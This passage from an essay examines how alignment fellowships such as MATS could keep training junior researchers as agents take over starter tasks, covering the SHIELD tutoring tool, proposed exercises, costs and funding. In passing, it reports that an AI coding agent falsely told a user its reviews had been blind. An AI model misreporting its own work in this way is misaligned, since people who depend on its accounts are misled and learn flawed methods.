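Mehra, who works at the consultancy Accenture, and his colleagues built SHIELD, an add-on for a code editor. It instructs the coding agent, currently Claude Code, to record the reasons for every change, the alternatives it considered and its confidence. Other AI agents use a running record of what the developer has understood before to judge whether the change involves a concept she probably doesn't know. If so, SHIELD adds a question to a list she can open at any time. If her answer reveals a gap, she gets a short lesson, and later another question to check that she learned it.

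In a demonstration of SHIELD, a payment program retries failed messages at fixed intervals, and Claude Code changes it to wait longer after each failure, with some randomness added. SHIELD asks the developer to explain the key idea behind the change. Her answer is only partly right, so SHIELD writes her a lesson.

This takes no mentor time, and a fellow could use it all day. Mehra et al. had only a prototype when they wrote. They reported promising feedback from colleagues who saw it, and had planned user studies but not run any. The tool also relies on the agent's account of its own work. A lesson based on a false account, like Claude's report to beyarkay that its reviews had been blind, would teach a fellow to trust a broken method.

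In Ide's model, AI advisers partly make up for lost training, because experts who learned too little as novices can consult them. But novices who know they will have such an adviser later have less reason to learn from an expert now.

### What employers asked MATS for

The hiring managers and research leads Teichman interviewed also made suggestions, mostly about how to recognise good researchers. They said three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. So they wanted to watch candidates for longer, in realistic conditions, before hiring them.

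Some instead wanted a four-week work trial. MATS Research reports that this would let organisations screen four to five times as many candidates while producing less research, and that its value would be "purely identification". Only three such trials fit into twelve weeks, so the rest of the increase would have to come from taking more people at once, which requires more supervision. These trials select people who already have judgement, and nobody gains much judgement in four weeks of assessment. An organisation that replaced its fellowship with trials would hire more accurately but stop adding to the supply of researchers.

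Another suggestion was that each fellow leave the programme with a structured evaluation, in which her mentor rates her research taste, execution speed, communication, independence and other abilities. An evaluation at the end of a fellowship only helps with hiring. If the mentor filled in the same form in week four and discussed it with her, she would also learn what to work on.

Among the technical suggestions, practice in a shared production codebase is the clearest example of training. Fellows would work on a computing cluster with large, existing model code, submit changes for review and deal with other people's changes. They would learn to navigate unfamiliar systems and coordinate with a team, skills that labs say newcomers lack. Somebody would have to build and maintain this setup, and MATS Research doesn't estimate the cost. The practice could only approximate work at a frontier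 lab, because people can't study how to put safety methods into commercial models anywhere else. For policy fellows, the equivalent proposal is a placement in a congressional office, government agency or think tank.

### Four training tasks in one fellowship

Suppose a fellowship lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, or 480 hours, and includes four training tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand or two with an agent. The task times are invented but plausible for small pieces of research.

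| Task | What the fellow does | What the mentor checks | Sign that the task failed to teach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce a truth probe | Writes the code from the paper without AI and lists every choice the paper leaves open | Which choices changed the result, and why her numbers differ from the published ones | With a second paper, she spots missing details no better than a fellow who skipped the task |
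| Predict an evaluation | Writes the scoring program, gives probabilities for 40 results, then runs the tests and reads the transcripts | Her Brier score and her explanation of the worst misses | Her next 40 predictions, on her own project, score no better |
| Find planted errors | Checks ten finished analyses, half of them flawed, with code and data but no AI | The flaws she caught and the sound results she rejected | On new analyses she catches more flaws but rejects just as many more sound results |
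| Explain an agent's pipeline | Has an agent build the data pipeline for her project, then breaks it on purpose and rewrites the central part | Whether she can predict, without notes, what changing a given line would do | She can explain this pipeline but not the next one |

The four tasks take 80 hours instead of 8, and the extra 72 hours are 15% of the fellowship. They would be 18% of a ten-week programme like MATS's autumn 2026 cohort.

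To make up for 72 hours of exercises within the fellowship, a fellow would have to be about 18% more productive in the remaining 408 hours (72 / 408), which is a lot to expect from two weeks of training. If she then gets a six-month extension of about 1,040 hours, she only needs to be 5% more productive over the whole remaining period (72 / 1,448). Training tasks therefore make most sense where the programme expects fellows to stay in research, as MATS does, and much less sense for someone who expects AI to take over alignment research within a year.

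The checks also take up the mentor's time. At half an hour a task, they use two of the 12 hours a fellow gets if her mentor meets the MATS minimum of an hour a week. That is a sixth of the mentor's time with her, slightly more than the share of the fellow's own time that the tasks take. A research manager could do the planted-error check, which has an answer key, and leave the mentor to discuss with the fellow why a result came out differently.

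She should reproduce the probe in the first week, before it would take time away from a project of her own. The prediction task could come in week two, so that she keeps making predictions throughout her own research. Explaining the pipeline has to wait until she needs one, perhaps in week five or six. This task is less of a burden than the table suggests, because some of the faults she finds would otherwise have ended up in her paper.

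All fellows get better over 12 weeks, so improvement alone doesn't show that a task worked. The programme could have half of its fellows look for planted errors in week three and the other half in week nine, and give everyone a new set of analyses to check in week eight. If the half that has already done the task doesn't do better, the programme can drop the task and free that time for later fellows.

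### Who would pay

At MATS's stipend of $1,250 a week, 72 hours cost $2,250 per fellow, or $270,000 for 120 fellows, excluding housing and the mentor's time. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which MATS Research thanks for keeping its programme running, would pay for this. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, which does not currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentorship, is almost 600 times that total.

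Economists who worry about lost training have mainly considered what governments could do. Ide suggests subsidies for mentoring and training, taxes on the automation of entry-level work, and incentives to develop AI that complements workers instead of replacing them. Funders of alignment research could introduce the subsidies immediately. They already pay fellows, and they could also pay mentors or pay organisations to release senior staff for a day a week.

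Only a government could impose the tax, but a lab or a funder could do something similar by setting aside a share of its spending on agents to train junior researchers. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used $600 of agent time a day at list prices. A 5% levy on that would raise $30 a day, or about $7,500 a year, per researcher. Across 100 researchers it would raise $750,000 a year, enough to cover stipends and computing power for 19 MATS fellows for 12 weeks. The drawback is that a levy makes automated alignment research more expensive. Anyone who shares Christiano's fears about the next three years will want more of that research sooner.

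The third suggestion avoids that conflict. In Ide's model, tools that help novices avoid mistakes make them easier to supervise, so experts hire more novices, and both present output and long-run growth rise. In alignment, such a tool might check a fellow's plots for missing controls the day before she meets her mentor. Its designers would need to ensure that it pointed her towards the problem without solving it for her.

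Rayo told Kellogg Insight that trainees could pay for their training afterwards by working for the same employer at lower pay for a long time, or that the government could offer grants or loans. He said the first is costly for the apprentice and the second for society. A long period of low pay would suit alignment badly, because a fellow with an offer from a lab might refuse the low pay, and donors mostly care that she stays in alignment, not who employs her. A donor could treat the stipend as a loan and cancel it if she stays in alignment for, say, two years. Someone would have to decide which jobs at an AI lab count as alignment, and people would argue about it.

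Loans that let fellows pay their mentors would not solve the whole problem either. Ide finds that experts would train too few novices even if novices could pay, because outsiders can't observe tacit knowledge and so experts can't charge its full value. Publishing how each mentor's former fellows did on tests like those in the table might help by making good teaching easier to recognise and reward.

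In a variation on his model, automation displaces novices for only twenty years before firms create new junior roles. Growth then recovers, but the economy's stock of tacit knowledge is permanently smaller. A donor who plans to pay for training later, once the effects of agents are clearer, should allow for a similar loss.

### Reasons to doubt training tasks

People may learn more when someone depends on their work. A junior researcher whose evaluation was late held up a paper, but a fellow who fails to reproduce a famous result lets nobody down. Olah advises against forcing oneself to work on unexciting problems, because people are much less effective at them. For researchers without hands-on experience, he suggests helping with somebody else's project, which is close to a starter task. This is still possible where a mentor is willing to wait a week for something an agent could do that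 afternoon. Professions do use exercises in which no real work is at stake, and Mehra and colleagues note proposals to protect the skills of pilots and doctors through simulated scenarios and a minimum amount of unaided practice. But pilots' simulator checks still have consequences, because pilots must pass them to keep flying.

Fellows don't have to do these exercises, and they have good reasons to skip them. Employers judge them largely on papers, and Nanda tells newcomers that good public research is their best credential. With a deadline near, a fellow may let an agent reproduce the probe and spend the 18 hours on her own project. Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI when they weren't supposed to, though they had much less to gain than a fellow does.

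Young researchers seem to want to keep this work. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) analysed a *Nature* survey of 3,785 PhD students in science and medicine. The largest group, 44%, was fairly comfortable using AI to follow and summarise the literature but much less so for analysing data or designing experiments. Another 34% disliked using it for any research task, and only 16% were comfortable with all of them. But the students chose to take part, the survey dates from May and June 2025, and these figures measure comfort rather than use. More than half of the students were already using AI for their research at least weekly.

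Fellowships could use that preference by including task results in the mentor's evaluation, which employers read. The exercises would then count toward getting a job, but fellows would also have more reason to cheat, so at least the final checks would have to be done in person.

The most basic objection is that nobody knows which starter tasks taught anything, so every task in the table is a guess about what mattered in the old work. People who reproduced a paper may have learned a great deal from doing it, or they may have learned mainly from talking with a mentor about why their numbers were wrong. If they learned mainly from the conversation, the money would be better spent on mentors. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, the $2,250 would buy 15 more hours with a mentor, which would more than double the MATS minimum. But Teichman's interviewees were short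 of mentors' time even when they had the money.
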